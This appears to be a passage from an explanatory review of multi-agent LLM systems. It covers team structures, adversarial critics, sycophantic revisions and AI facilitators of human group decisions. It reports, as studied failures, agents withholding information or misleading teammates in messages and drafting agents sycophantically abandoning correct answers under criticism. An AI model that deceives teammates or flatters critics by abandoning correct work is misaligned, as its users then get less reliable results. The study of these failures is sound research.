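| One agent | 46.6% |
| Separate agents with no contact | 37.0% |
| Agents that discuss as peers | 47.7% |
| Lead agent with workers | 46.3% |
| Lead agent, with workers also in contact | 45.2% |

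Agents that divided the work without any contact did worse than one agent. Adding a lead or a discussion made up the loss, but on average neither made the team much better than one agent. The paper's figure that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times comes from an analysis of the tokens in their transcripts, but the task failure rate rose by a factor of 1.18, from 53.4% to 63.0%.

Kim and colleagues propose staying with one agent when it already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They derive this threshold from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the mean. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

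The exact threshold deserves little weight. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The evidence for the second coefficient is only suggestive after correction for the number of effects tested. Some task averages also don't fit the threshold. Peer discussion slightly raised the score on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a lead agent lowered it on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The broader idea that a team has less to add when one agent already does well is sensible and fits most of the results.

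The experiment probably put teams at a disadvantage in two ways. The average budget was only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and team members had to share it, so each had little left for thinking after reading the others' messages. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Assigning different models to different roles did not readily improve these results. In a small follow-up on web research, teams with a lead scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when they mixed models than when every member used the stronger one. In the mixed teams, a strong model was more useful among the workers than as the lead.

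### Private information and special tools

Giving each role its own information keeps contexts short, but the group then has to combine that information. Anthropic tested how well groups do this with hidden profiles, in which four agents, each with only some of the facts, chose between two options, such as job candidates. In 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

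This is a strong argument for using one agent when the facts fit into one context and nothing prevents the agent from seeing them all. Separate roles make more sense when the material is too long for one context, as with the retrieval agents described earlier, or when confidentiality rules prevent one agent from seeing all the facts. Even then, the agents need an explicit instruction to report facts that only they have.

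Tools raise a similar problem, since a specialist is useful only if the coordinator calls on it. *MonoScale* (2026) describes two teams of ten agents working on a scientific question that depended on an image in a paper. Both teams included an agent that could examine images. The first team's coordinator sent the question to a search agent, which relied on text. The second team's coordinator had learned during a warm-up period that the image agent could read figures inside papers, so it chose that agent, which found the answer in the image. This is a single case, but the remedy takes little effort. A role description should list what the agent can do in enough detail for the coordinator to match it with a task, and "image expert" may be too vague.

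### Roles in larger teams

Anthropic also tried assigning roles in much larger teams. It gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Some teams were told only to organise themselves. Others had prescribed groups for programming, artistic direction and play-testing, or a single agent as chief executive that assigned the work. The company reports that the choice of structure "did not make much difference", and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

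These results are too poor to show that roles are useless, because a modest benefit would be hard to see in a game that none of the agents could play. Anthropic also reports no single-agent game for comparison. The choice of model, though, clearly affected how the teams coordinated. With 80 agents, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams avoided conflicts mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files widely and also got most of their changes accepted.

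Agents can also specialise without being told to. In another trial, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum where they could talk. The agents built their own tools and began to focus on particular kinds of flaw. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both sets, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

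Larger teams also communicate more. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one agent took an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task, while a team with a lead took 27.7. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had around eight agents. This result covers only token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents build the best application.

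### Failures that role design can address

Another way to judge roles is to ask what goes wrong in teams and whether dividing responsibility differently would have prevented it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this taxonomy covers 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks and has three broad groups. System design issues include ignoring the task's instructions and repeating steps. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

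Some of these failures have fairly direct remedies in the way a team assigns roles.

| Failure | Change that could help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its role | Withhold the tools it would need | It can still mislead others in messages |
| An agent ignores a colleague's objection | Require that colleague's approval | The colleague may be wrong |
| Nobody asks for a missing fact | Make one member responsible for finding gaps | That member may not recognise the gap |
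| Nobody checks the result | Name a checker and list the checks | The checker may accept a wrong answer |
| The group stops too early | Let one member decide when the work meets set criteria | The criteria may be incomplete |
| An agent repeats steps or acts against its own reasoning | Little; this needs a better model or harness | |

The failures in the last row can be common. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own system, in which agents investigate problems. Of that system's failures, 15.7% were repeated steps, 13.2% were actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning, and only 1.5% were agents acting outside their roles. The proportions will differ in other systems, but these suggest that defining roles more strictly would have prevented few of this system's failures.

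In an early version of their study, Cemri and colleagues refined the agents' role definitions and the way the system coordinated them, but found that these changes were not enough, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They do not expect better models to be enough either, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, where capable people can still fail badly if the structure is flawed. Their taxonomy describes only teams, so it can't show how often one agent would have failed at the same tasks. A lone agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, although only agents in a team can ignore a colleague. These results also don't cover safety, which dividing the work can make worse even when the task succeeds.

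Having agents check one another's work may prevent some errors but can cause others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. A designated checker might have caught this. In the other, the agents criticised one another's estimates, which led the group to abandon a correct minority view.

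## When does an adversarial critic improve an agent's work?

An adversarial critic is told to find faults in another agent's draft, which the drafting agent then revises. The river charity's critic improved the budget this way when it caught that the draft claimed £10,500 for overheads instead of £7,000. But if the draft had already claimed the correct £7,000 and the critic had read only the original call, which allows 15%, it could have objected that the charity was claiming £3,500 too little. If the drafting agent had agreed, its revision would have introduced an error.

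The value of a critic depends on how often it leads an agent to correct a wrong answer and how often it leads the agent to abandon a right one. Neither rate can be worked out from final accuracy alone. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both for Qwen3-max, a large Chinese model, which answered multiple-choice science questions and then received feedback that did not reveal the answer. On biology questions, the model changed 4.65% of its answers from wrong to right after the feedback and 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. On chemistry and earth science questions, its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

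### Debate about dirty data

The most detailed evidence on when critics help comes from data cleaning, the work of finding and fixing errors in tables. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, compared a single agent with a drafting agent and a critic, an arrangement they call debate. The critic checked each proposal against the table and could accept it, reject it or ask for a revision, for up to three rounds. They tested four models that are now fairly old, on three benchmarks:

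- AutoDCWorkflow asks for a series of cleaning operations, such as splitting names and standardising dates. The main score is the share of operations that refer to columns that exist. Each model attempted 50 tasks, except Gemini, which attempted 20.
- MaTElDa asks which cells contain errors, in 100 real tables with errors planted in them. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong cells that the agent flags).
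- MMTU asks questions about tables, such as what a missing value should be or whether two records describe the same thing. Three of the models answered 200 questions each.

| Model | Workflows, alone | Workflows, with critic | Error detection, alone | Error detection, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.191 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.796 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.388 |
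| Qwen3 235B | 0.912 | 0.785 | 0.150 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.145 | 0.219 |

With the critic, workflow scores fell for all four models, by 1.6 to 15.5 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although Claude's score fell significantly, by 7.0 points, in a later test with 84 tasks. The critic also made Claude's results more extreme. Perfect workflows rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but two workflows failed completely, when none had before.

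All four models detected errors significantly better with the critic, but Gemini's gain is mostly an artefact. Working alone, Gemini scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because software could not read the format of its answers. Once Parmar and colleagues gave it stricter format instructions, it scored 0.374 alone, and the critic's advantage shrank to 0.014. Claude's gain looks sounder. With the critic, its precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and its recall from 0.172 to 0.441, and it did better on 80 of the 100 tables.

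The critic increased Claude's token use more than sixfold, so the extra computation might explain the gain. To check, Parmar and colleagues had Claude attempt each table five times and take a majority vote. The vote scored 0.176, slightly worse than a single attempt, because the attempts tended to miss the same errors. Although the vote used less than half as many tokens as the debate, there was no sign that repetition helped.

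On MMTU, none of the differences between Claude's results with and without the critic was significant. The largest was in filling in missing values, where the critic changed seven right answers to wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer.

A critic seems to help when it can check each item separately against the source, whether the agent is finding items or producing them. Parmar and colleagues tested whether critics help only with finding by setting further tasks on the MaTElDa tables. When Claude had to repair the errors, which means producing new values, the critic raised its F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. When Claude had to give a single answer describing a table, the critic lowered its accuracy from 0.920 to 0.770. The critic can compare a repaired cell with the rest of the table, but it cannot look up a missing value there.

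### When rescue outweighs damage

Parmar and colleagues turn this into a condition with three quantities. Let g be the drafting agent's accuracy, the probability that an item is right before any criticism. Let c be the critic's accuracy, the probability that it judges an item correctly. Let f be the probability that the drafting agent fixes an error once the critic has identified it. (The paper calls them p_g, p_c and p_r.)

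To rescue an item, the item must be wrong, the critic must notice, and the repair must work, which has probability (1 − g)cf. To destroy one, the item must be right and the critic must object anyway, which has probability g(1 − c). The critic helps when

(1 − g)cf > g(1 − c).

Dividing both sides by (1 − g)(1 − c) gives

f × c/(1 − c) > g/(1 − g).

An adversarial critic improves an agent's work only if the critic's odds of being right, multiplied by the chance of a repair, exceed the drafting agent's odds of being right.

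Suppose the drafting agent is right 80% of the time (g = 0.8) and the critic 85% (c = 0.85). Out of 1,000 items, the agent gets 800 right, and the critic wrongly objects to 120 of them. The critic also catches 170 of the 200 wrong items. If 60% of repairs work (f = 0.6), the group rescues 102 wrong items but spoils 120 right ones, so the critic makes the results worse overall. If 90% of repairs work, the group rescues 153 items and the critic helps. The break-even repair rate is about 71%.

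In both cases the critic is more accurate than the drafting agent, so greater accuracy is not enough. At one point the paper reduces the condition to c > g, but that is correct only if every repair succeeds, and in practice many fail. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, reports that *Detection Without Correction* found that agents that suspected an error replaced it with another wrong answer between 53% and 94% of the time. Even at a 53% failure rate, a critic working with the drafting agent above would need to be right about 89% of the time to break even.

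The derivation assumes that the critic judges each item independently and with equal accuracy, and that one correction does not affect others. The last assumption is often false for workflows, because if a critic wrongly persuades an agent to delete a step, later steps may stop working too. Parmar and colleagues estimate that each bad objection to a workflow corrupted about 1.3 operations.

They report that the condition correctly predicts the direction of every result in their study. In 19 published comparisons, they found no case where it predicted a benefit and debate did harm, although some predicted benefits did not appear because the drafting agent was already accurate. This support is weaker than it sounds because they mostly rated critic accuracy as "high" or "low" according to whether the critic could look up evidence, and gave repair rates round values such as 0.2 or 0.5. When they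 put a number on critic accuracy for error detection, they used the precision of the finished debate, which is part of the result the condition was supposed to predict. The algebra is sound given its assumptions, but the experiments support a looser rule that a critic is more likely to help when it can check each item and the correction is obvious.

### Missed errors and false objections

The condition uses one number, c, for both the ability to notice errors and the ability to leave correct work alone. Tanveer measured them separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected the same solutions without seeing the correct answers, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

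| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Rescued | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the solver | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The first two reviewers gave 75 and 78 correct verdicts out of 100, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes them. But the model reviewing its own work rejected 18 of its right answers, a third of the total. This did little harm only because the solver kept its original answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had done so in all 18, the final score would have been 43, well below the score with no reviewer.

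This was a small pilot with one solver. The rise from 52 to 64 was statistically significant, but the difference between 58 and 64 was not. Still, the pilot gives some reason to measure a critic's false objections as well as the mistakes it catches. Ruth could do this at the river charity by giving the critic some passages with planted mistakes and some that she has already checked.

Separating the two abilities also helps explain why a critic can improve work that is already very good. Parmar and colleagues advise that a critic adds little when the drafting agent is right more than 90% of the time, but Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, found a useful gain above that level. Their agent recommended whether to insure a business, and a critic running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed the recommendation before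 a person saw it. Accuracy on 500 curated cases rose from 92% to 96%, and the number of risky applicants the agent wrongly recommended insuring fell from 18 to 5.

The critic caught 87% of genuine problems, and 91% of corrections succeeded. With g = 0.92, c = 0.87 and f = 0.91, rescue is 0.063 and damage is 0.120, so the condition predicts that this critic would do harm. The prediction fails because the condition treats the 13% of problems the critic missed as if it were the share of good recommendations it spoiled. About one in eight of the critic's objections was false, but a false objection to a detail may leave the decision unchanged. For example, one restaurant's application said that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The critic noticed, and the agent made its offer conditional on an explanation. If the menu had been out of date, the applicant would have had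 to answer a question but would probably still have got the policy.

### Critics that run code

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues showing that models could not reliably correct themselves without outside help. It also cites a system called CRITIC, which did better when it checked answers with tools. Parmar and colleagues tried something similar by letting their critic write and run Python code on the table. They also tried a stricter drafting agent, which acted only on objections that cited specific evidence from the data. The scores below are for Claude on workflow generation.

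| Arrangement | Score | Change from one agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.814 | |
| One agent, checking its own work with code | 0.801 | −1.3 |
| Critic without code | 0.743 | −7.0 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Critic with code, drafting agent requires evidence | 0.867 | +5.3 |

Only the 7.0-point loss and the 5.3-point gain were statistically significant. Running code makes the critic more accurate because it can check for a problem before objecting, for example by counting the duplicates in a column. The evidence rule matters because Claude accepted too many objections without it. In an analysis of 50 tasks with the critic that could not run code, Claude accepted 95.3% of objections, and slightly more than half of the operations it added as a result addressed problems that did not exist. Under the evidence rule it accepted 60.3%. Qwen3 accepted only about 60% without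 the rule, and letting its critic run code was enough to turn an 11.4-point loss into a 2.4-point gain, though that gain may be noise.

Parmar and colleagues say self-checking fails because a model is about as accurate when it checks its work as when it wrote it, so c is close to g. This is plausible, because although code can test any assumption, the model has to think of testing it. An agent that assumed every date in a column was in the same format has little reason to check the formats, and a critic told to doubt the draft is more likely to check them.

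The experiment does not prove the claim that a separate critic is essential. The self-checking agent had the code but not the evidence rule, so the fair comparison is with the critic that also had the code without the rule. Their scores differ by only 1.6 points. An agent that checked its own work under the evidence rule might have done better, but the study didn't include one. The score also mainly measures whether operations refer to real columns, which a few lines of ordinary software could check without a critic.

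An accurate check helps only if the next agent applies the correction properly. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of agents with a program that compared figures with their sources after every hand-off. The program wrongly rejected a figure in only one of its 266 interventions, but in 87 of them the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. Checking after every hand-off raised the share of errors corrected from 26.6% to 54.0%, while a single check at the end did not raise it, because no agent remained to make the correction. The paper proposes putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. For the charity, "replace £10,500 with £7,000 (answer 12)" would be safer than "the overheads figure is too high".

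### What to tell the critic

Developers might try to avoid false objections by rewording the critic's instructions. Parmar and colleagues tested six versions with Claude. The table gives each version's difference from a single agent, in percentage points.

| Critic's instructions | Workflows | Missing values | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 |
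| The same without adversarial language | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 |
| Check the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Act as a constructive collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 |
| Follow a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 |

No version of the critic was best at everything, and none improved results on missing values. The ranking is uncertain because half of the results for workflows and error detection come from only 20 tasks each. The critics also did not always improve error detection. On MMTU's own error-detection questions, the changes ranged from a gain of 4 points with the constructive critic to a loss of 16 with the minimal one.

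One item on the checklist was to check whether a value appeared in the table. That is a sensible way to catch an invented column or record, but a correct replacement for a missing value doesn't have to appear anywhere else, and the critic wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers. The charity would have the same problem if it told its critic to reject any sentence without a source in the folder, because a proposal has to include new plans.

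Aggressive instructions also produce more objections. The critic told to challenge every claim raised an average of 23.5 points per task, while the fact-checking and checklist critics raised about three. When the drafting agent accepts nearly everything, each extra objection is another chance to make the draft worse. A critic therefore needs to be allowed to report no problems. Roy and Singh told theirs to check every stated fact against the application and list problems by severity. If it found none, it had to say so and explain why. They allowed only one round of revision.

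The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reviews an agent operating an app. It is instructed to stop pursuing the original task, which keeps it from carrying on with the agent's work. It must check the app's current state with its tools, change nothing, and finish with a one-line verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". An "incorrect" verdict must come with a better next step. If the river charity's critic also ended with a plain verdict, software could more easily decide whether to send the draft back.

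### Drafting agents that give in

A more accurate critic raises fewer false objections, but the drafting agent still has to resist those that remain. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it, and telling the agent to stand firm is a poor remedy. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, made such instructions progressively stronger and found that agents resisted more false hints only by rejecting more valid ones too.

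Bui proposes instead that the agent privately record its evidence for each claim, and its confidence in it, before reading any criticism. The charity's drafting agent might record 0.95 confidence that the overheads limit is 10%, citing answer 12, and 0.4 confidence that the landowner will allow sampling, which it has not checked. If the critic then says only that the overheads look wrong, the agent keeps the figure and asks what is wrong with it. If the critic cites a later answer from the foundation, the agent checks that answer and changes the figure if necessary. The agent is less resistant to an objection about the landowner, because its record shows that nobody has confirmed permission.

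Bui tested five Gemini models. In one experiment, the models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met without a record, and 0.02% with one. A second experiment used finished reports and calculations. In 75 trials, a good draft received a mistaken complaint, and in the other 25, a flawed draft received a valid one.

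| Method | Good drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 | 24 |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 9 | 23 |

Most of the benefit comes from the timing, because an agent that writes its record after reading a complaint tends to write one that agrees with the complaint.

The method works less well when the agent's confidence rests on guesses. In a test of financial analysis, smaller models stuck to wrong first calculations and rejected useful hints. In a programming task, making a record too early could also commit an agent to unfinished code. The complaints came from simulated users, who mostly objected briefly and without evidence. A critic agent can produce a long, specific and false argument, which may be harder to resist.

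Developers who can retrain a model can also train it to handle criticism. Xu and colleagues point out that rewarding a model only for its final answer gives the same credit for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one, and the same penalty for abandoning a right answer as for staying wrong. Their method, ReCrit, instead scores how the answer changes after feedback. The model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and loses 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. The feedback during training is sometimes hostile, sometimes neutral and sometimes supportive, so the model can't learn to change its answer whenever someone objects.

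With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewarding only the final answer barely changed the average gain from feedback, which was 0.11 points before training and 0.17 after. Scoring the change raised the gain to 4.21 points. The full system, which adds a separate model to settle the final answer, gained 8.97 points and reached 55.59% accuracy after feedback, compared with 45.40% for the untrained model. It changed 13.54% of answers from wrong to right, but it also changed 4.58% from right to wrong, up from 2.68% for the untrained model. Without the separate model, only 1.68% went from right to wrong, but fewer were corrected. A team that cares more about protecting good work than fixing bad work might prefer that version.

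### Calling the critic only when it is likely to help

In Roy and Singh's system, the critic raised the cost of each insurance case from about $0.29 to $0.55 and added five minutes. Accuracy rose from 85% to 93% on complex cases but only from 98% to 99% on simple ones, so most of the extra spending on simple cases did not improve accuracy.

Selective critique can also improve the results, provided the difficult items can be identified. Suppose the drafting agent's 80% accuracy is an average of 95% on two-thirds of its items and 50% on the rest. With c = 0.85 and f = 0.6, a critic that reviews everything lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, as before. If it reviews only the difficult third, it rescues 25.5% of those items and damages 7.5%, which raises overall accuracy by 6 points with a third as many reviews.

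In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) use the agent's uncertainty to decide when to call a critic. At each step, their software calculates how likely the agent is to choose each permitted action. It calls the critic when the probability is spread over many actions or when the two most likely actions have nearly equal probabilities. They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text, with a 7-billion-parameter model.

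| Use of the critic | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| At every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| When the agent is uncertain | 78.3% | 56,000 |

The agent also learned from its successes during the test, but learning alone does not explain the result, because the agent completed only a third of the tasks when it learned without a critic. The saving in tokens over constant criticism is better established than the gain in success. Another system that consulted a critic at every step used 341,000 tokens per task, but it reached a 74.2% success rate when Park and colleagues let it learn in the same way. Larger models may benefit less because they make fewer mistakes.

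Reviewing only what the drafting agent is unsure about would miss its confident mistakes, such as copying the 15% limit from the foundation's original call. The river charity could therefore send the critic every figure the foundation sets, however sure the agent is, and use the agent's uncertainty to choose what else to review.

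## Does an AI devil's advocate help people decide together?

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the option the group favours, whatever that member privately thinks. The role is meant to make the group examine its first idea instead of accepting it because nobody wanted to object. People in a meeting may ignore the devil's advocate, whereas models often give in too easily when a critic challenges an agent's draft.

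### Assigned and sincere dissent

Sincere dissenters tend to influence a group more than people who disagree only because they were assigned to. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported this in 2001, and *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a limit of the devil's advocate technique. People arguing for a position they do not hold may struggle to make a fresh or persuasive case. The role can also be uncomfortable, because they still worry about whether the others will accept them.

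An AI can contradict the person who sets everyone's pay without the discomfort of risking its place in the group. But a model instructed to argue against a choice is still an assigned dissenter without conviction, although Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer genuine opposing views. The people in the meeting usually know that the model was told to disagree.

Software may have a more practical advantage in timing, because it can read every message and object only when the group seems to be agreeing too fast.

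### The hiring experiment

Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that works this way and tested it on 414 people in 138 groups of three, using the hiring task described earlier. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings, only one of which every member could see, and the other two candidates had three each. After at least five minutes of text chat, the members voted separately. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose the best candidate.

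A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third shared one, and a third had a private one for each member. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with either kind. With the two kinds combined, the odds of success were 2.69 times as high with facilitation as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009), but its size is uncertain.

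The table shows how all the groups voted. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's odds ratios for unanimous votes, which were 4.11 with private facilitation and 4.75 with group-wide facilitation.

| Facilitation | Unanimous for the best candidate | Unanimous for another candidate | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Group-wide | 26 | 12 | 8 |

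Facilitation mainly turned split votes into unanimous ones. Unanimous groups were right about as often without a facilitator (65%) as with one (69%). Unanimous votes for a wrong candidate did not become rarer, even though a devil's advocate is mainly meant to prevent hasty agreement on a wrong choice. The totals show only the net result, so the facilitator may still have kept some groups from choosing wrongly while others moved to a wrong choice. A two-to-one vote for the best candidate counted as a failure, so a committee that decides by majority might gain less than these figures suggest.

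Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher. However, they repeated facts that everyone already had only about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may help people act on the facts that do come out, though they treat this as exploratory.

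People rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight questions about its usefulness, and the difference was significant on seven. Some of those with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

### How the facilitator chose when to speak

Every ten seconds, the software checked the chat for new messages. If there were any, GPT-5 used a written guide to score three possible replies from 0 to 100 on how helpful each would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate argument.

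| Message | What raised its score | What lowered its score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics under discussion at once; people repeating points | A discussion that had only just begun; a recent summary |
| Nudge | A member silent for the last 8 to 10 messages, or one who had named no specific facts | Recent contributions from everyone; a recent nudge |
| Devil's advocate | Rapid agreement with no objections | Existing disagreement; no firm proposal to challenge; a recent devil's advocate message |

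The guide defined scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one. The facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. Córdova and colleagues chose this threshold partly by running pilot conversations to check that the facilitator didn't interrupt too much or leave silent members alone.

Suppose all three members have settled on candidate C after ten messages, and nobody has objected. GPT-5 might score a summary at 50, a nudge at 60 and a devil's advocate argument at 85. The software then sends GPT-5 a second request, to write the argument in under 75 words. The argument must state the group's current choice, name a rival and give strong reasons for choosing it, without inventing any ratings. If someone posts a new message while GPT-5 is working, the software discards the argument and scores the conversation again. This makes an objection to candidate C less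 likely to arrive after the group has moved on to candidate A.

The facilitator's instructions for the shared version listed the subjects on which each member had private information, such as mentorship and teaching for one person and funding for another, so it could prompt the right person about each subject. In most workplaces, somebody would first have to find out who knows what.

The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the facilitator in every facilitated group could also summarise and nudge. Nearly everyone saw a summary. In the private condition, 56% of people saw a devil's advocate message and 22% saw a nudge, compared with 76% and 59% in the group-wide condition. Comparing people who saw an objection with those who did not would be misleading, because the software sent objections to groups that agreed quickly, and those groups may be right more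 or less often than others. An experiment could isolate the devil's advocate's effect by randomly switching it off in half the groups while keeping the summaries and nudges.

### Two larger experiments without the gain

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a similar experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each good fact about a city counted as +1 and each bad one as −1. With all the facts counted, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and another, Myloria, scored 2. But every member received a selection of facts on which Myloria scored higher.

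Some groups worked without help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to track the pros and cons.

GPT-4o did get people to share more. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts on average than groups working alone, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the groups working alone. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed individual members more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages.

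The decisions did not improve. A majority chose Eldoron in 31% of groups working alone and 23% of groups with GPT-4o, and the differences among the four conditions were not statistically significant. The facts that came out in discussion favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o. Many groups therefore had the evidence they needed but still chose another city. In a statistical model, points in Myloria's score counted for nearly twice as much as points in Eldoron's. People seem to have kept favouring the city that had looked best at the start.

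In the second experiment, from Google DeepMind, 879 people divided $7,200 in real donations among nine charities (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). In each round, groups of three had five minutes to discuss three charities. The smaller of two studies compared different models as facilitators. The larger, with 675 people in 225 groups, compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator, and every group tried all three arrangements in random order.

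One facilitator summarised the discussion, while the other looked for specific problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason. It diagnosed premature agreement most often, 636 times, and usually responded by checking whether the agreement was real. Unlike Córdova and colleagues' facilitator, it did not argue for a rival option.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. On a scale where 100 means all three people divided the money identically, average agreement after discussion was 80.7 without a facilitator, 82.2 with summaries and 77.5 with the facilitator that looked for problems. Agreement had little room to increase, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in identical splits. The rules also encouraged agreement, because groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

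The facilitators seemed to affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators gave members' unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and with nine charities to compare, some differences would appear by chance. The mechanism is still plausible, because a facilitator that repeats "50/50/0" without saying that only one person proposed it can make it sound like the group's idea.

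Most people preferred having a facilitator, and many said it helped include everyone. But messages were spread about as unevenly among members as before, and people's ratings of how well the group heard them did not rise. Groups also exchanged about one fewer human message per discussion.

### Does the task explain the difference?

One explanation is that the hiring task had a correct answer, while dividing money among charities depends on what people value. This partly explains the DeepMind result. Everyone had the same information about the charities, so the facilitator had no hidden facts to bring out. More agreement would not have meant a better decision either, since three people can agree on a split without discussing it well, and can reasonably disagree even after a good discussion.

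But the city task also had a correct answer and hidden facts, and facilitation did not help there.

| | Hiring | City | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members' facts before discussion | Each member's favour a different candidate | Everyone's favour the same wrong city | The same for everyone |
| When the AI speaks | When a message scores above 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When the model judges that it would help |
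| Argues for a rival option | Yes | No | No |
| Measure of success | All three choose correctly | A majority chooses correctly | How closely the three splits match |
| Result without AI | 32.6% | 31% | 80.7 out of 100 |
| Result with AI | 56.5% | 23% | 82.2 or 77.5 out of 100 |

Members' initial preferences probably matter more than whether a correct answer exists. In every hiring group, one person's facts already favoured the best candidate, so the right choice was likely to have a sincere supporter from the start. In the city groups, nobody had a reason to support Eldoron until members pooled their facts, and by then everyone had a favourite.

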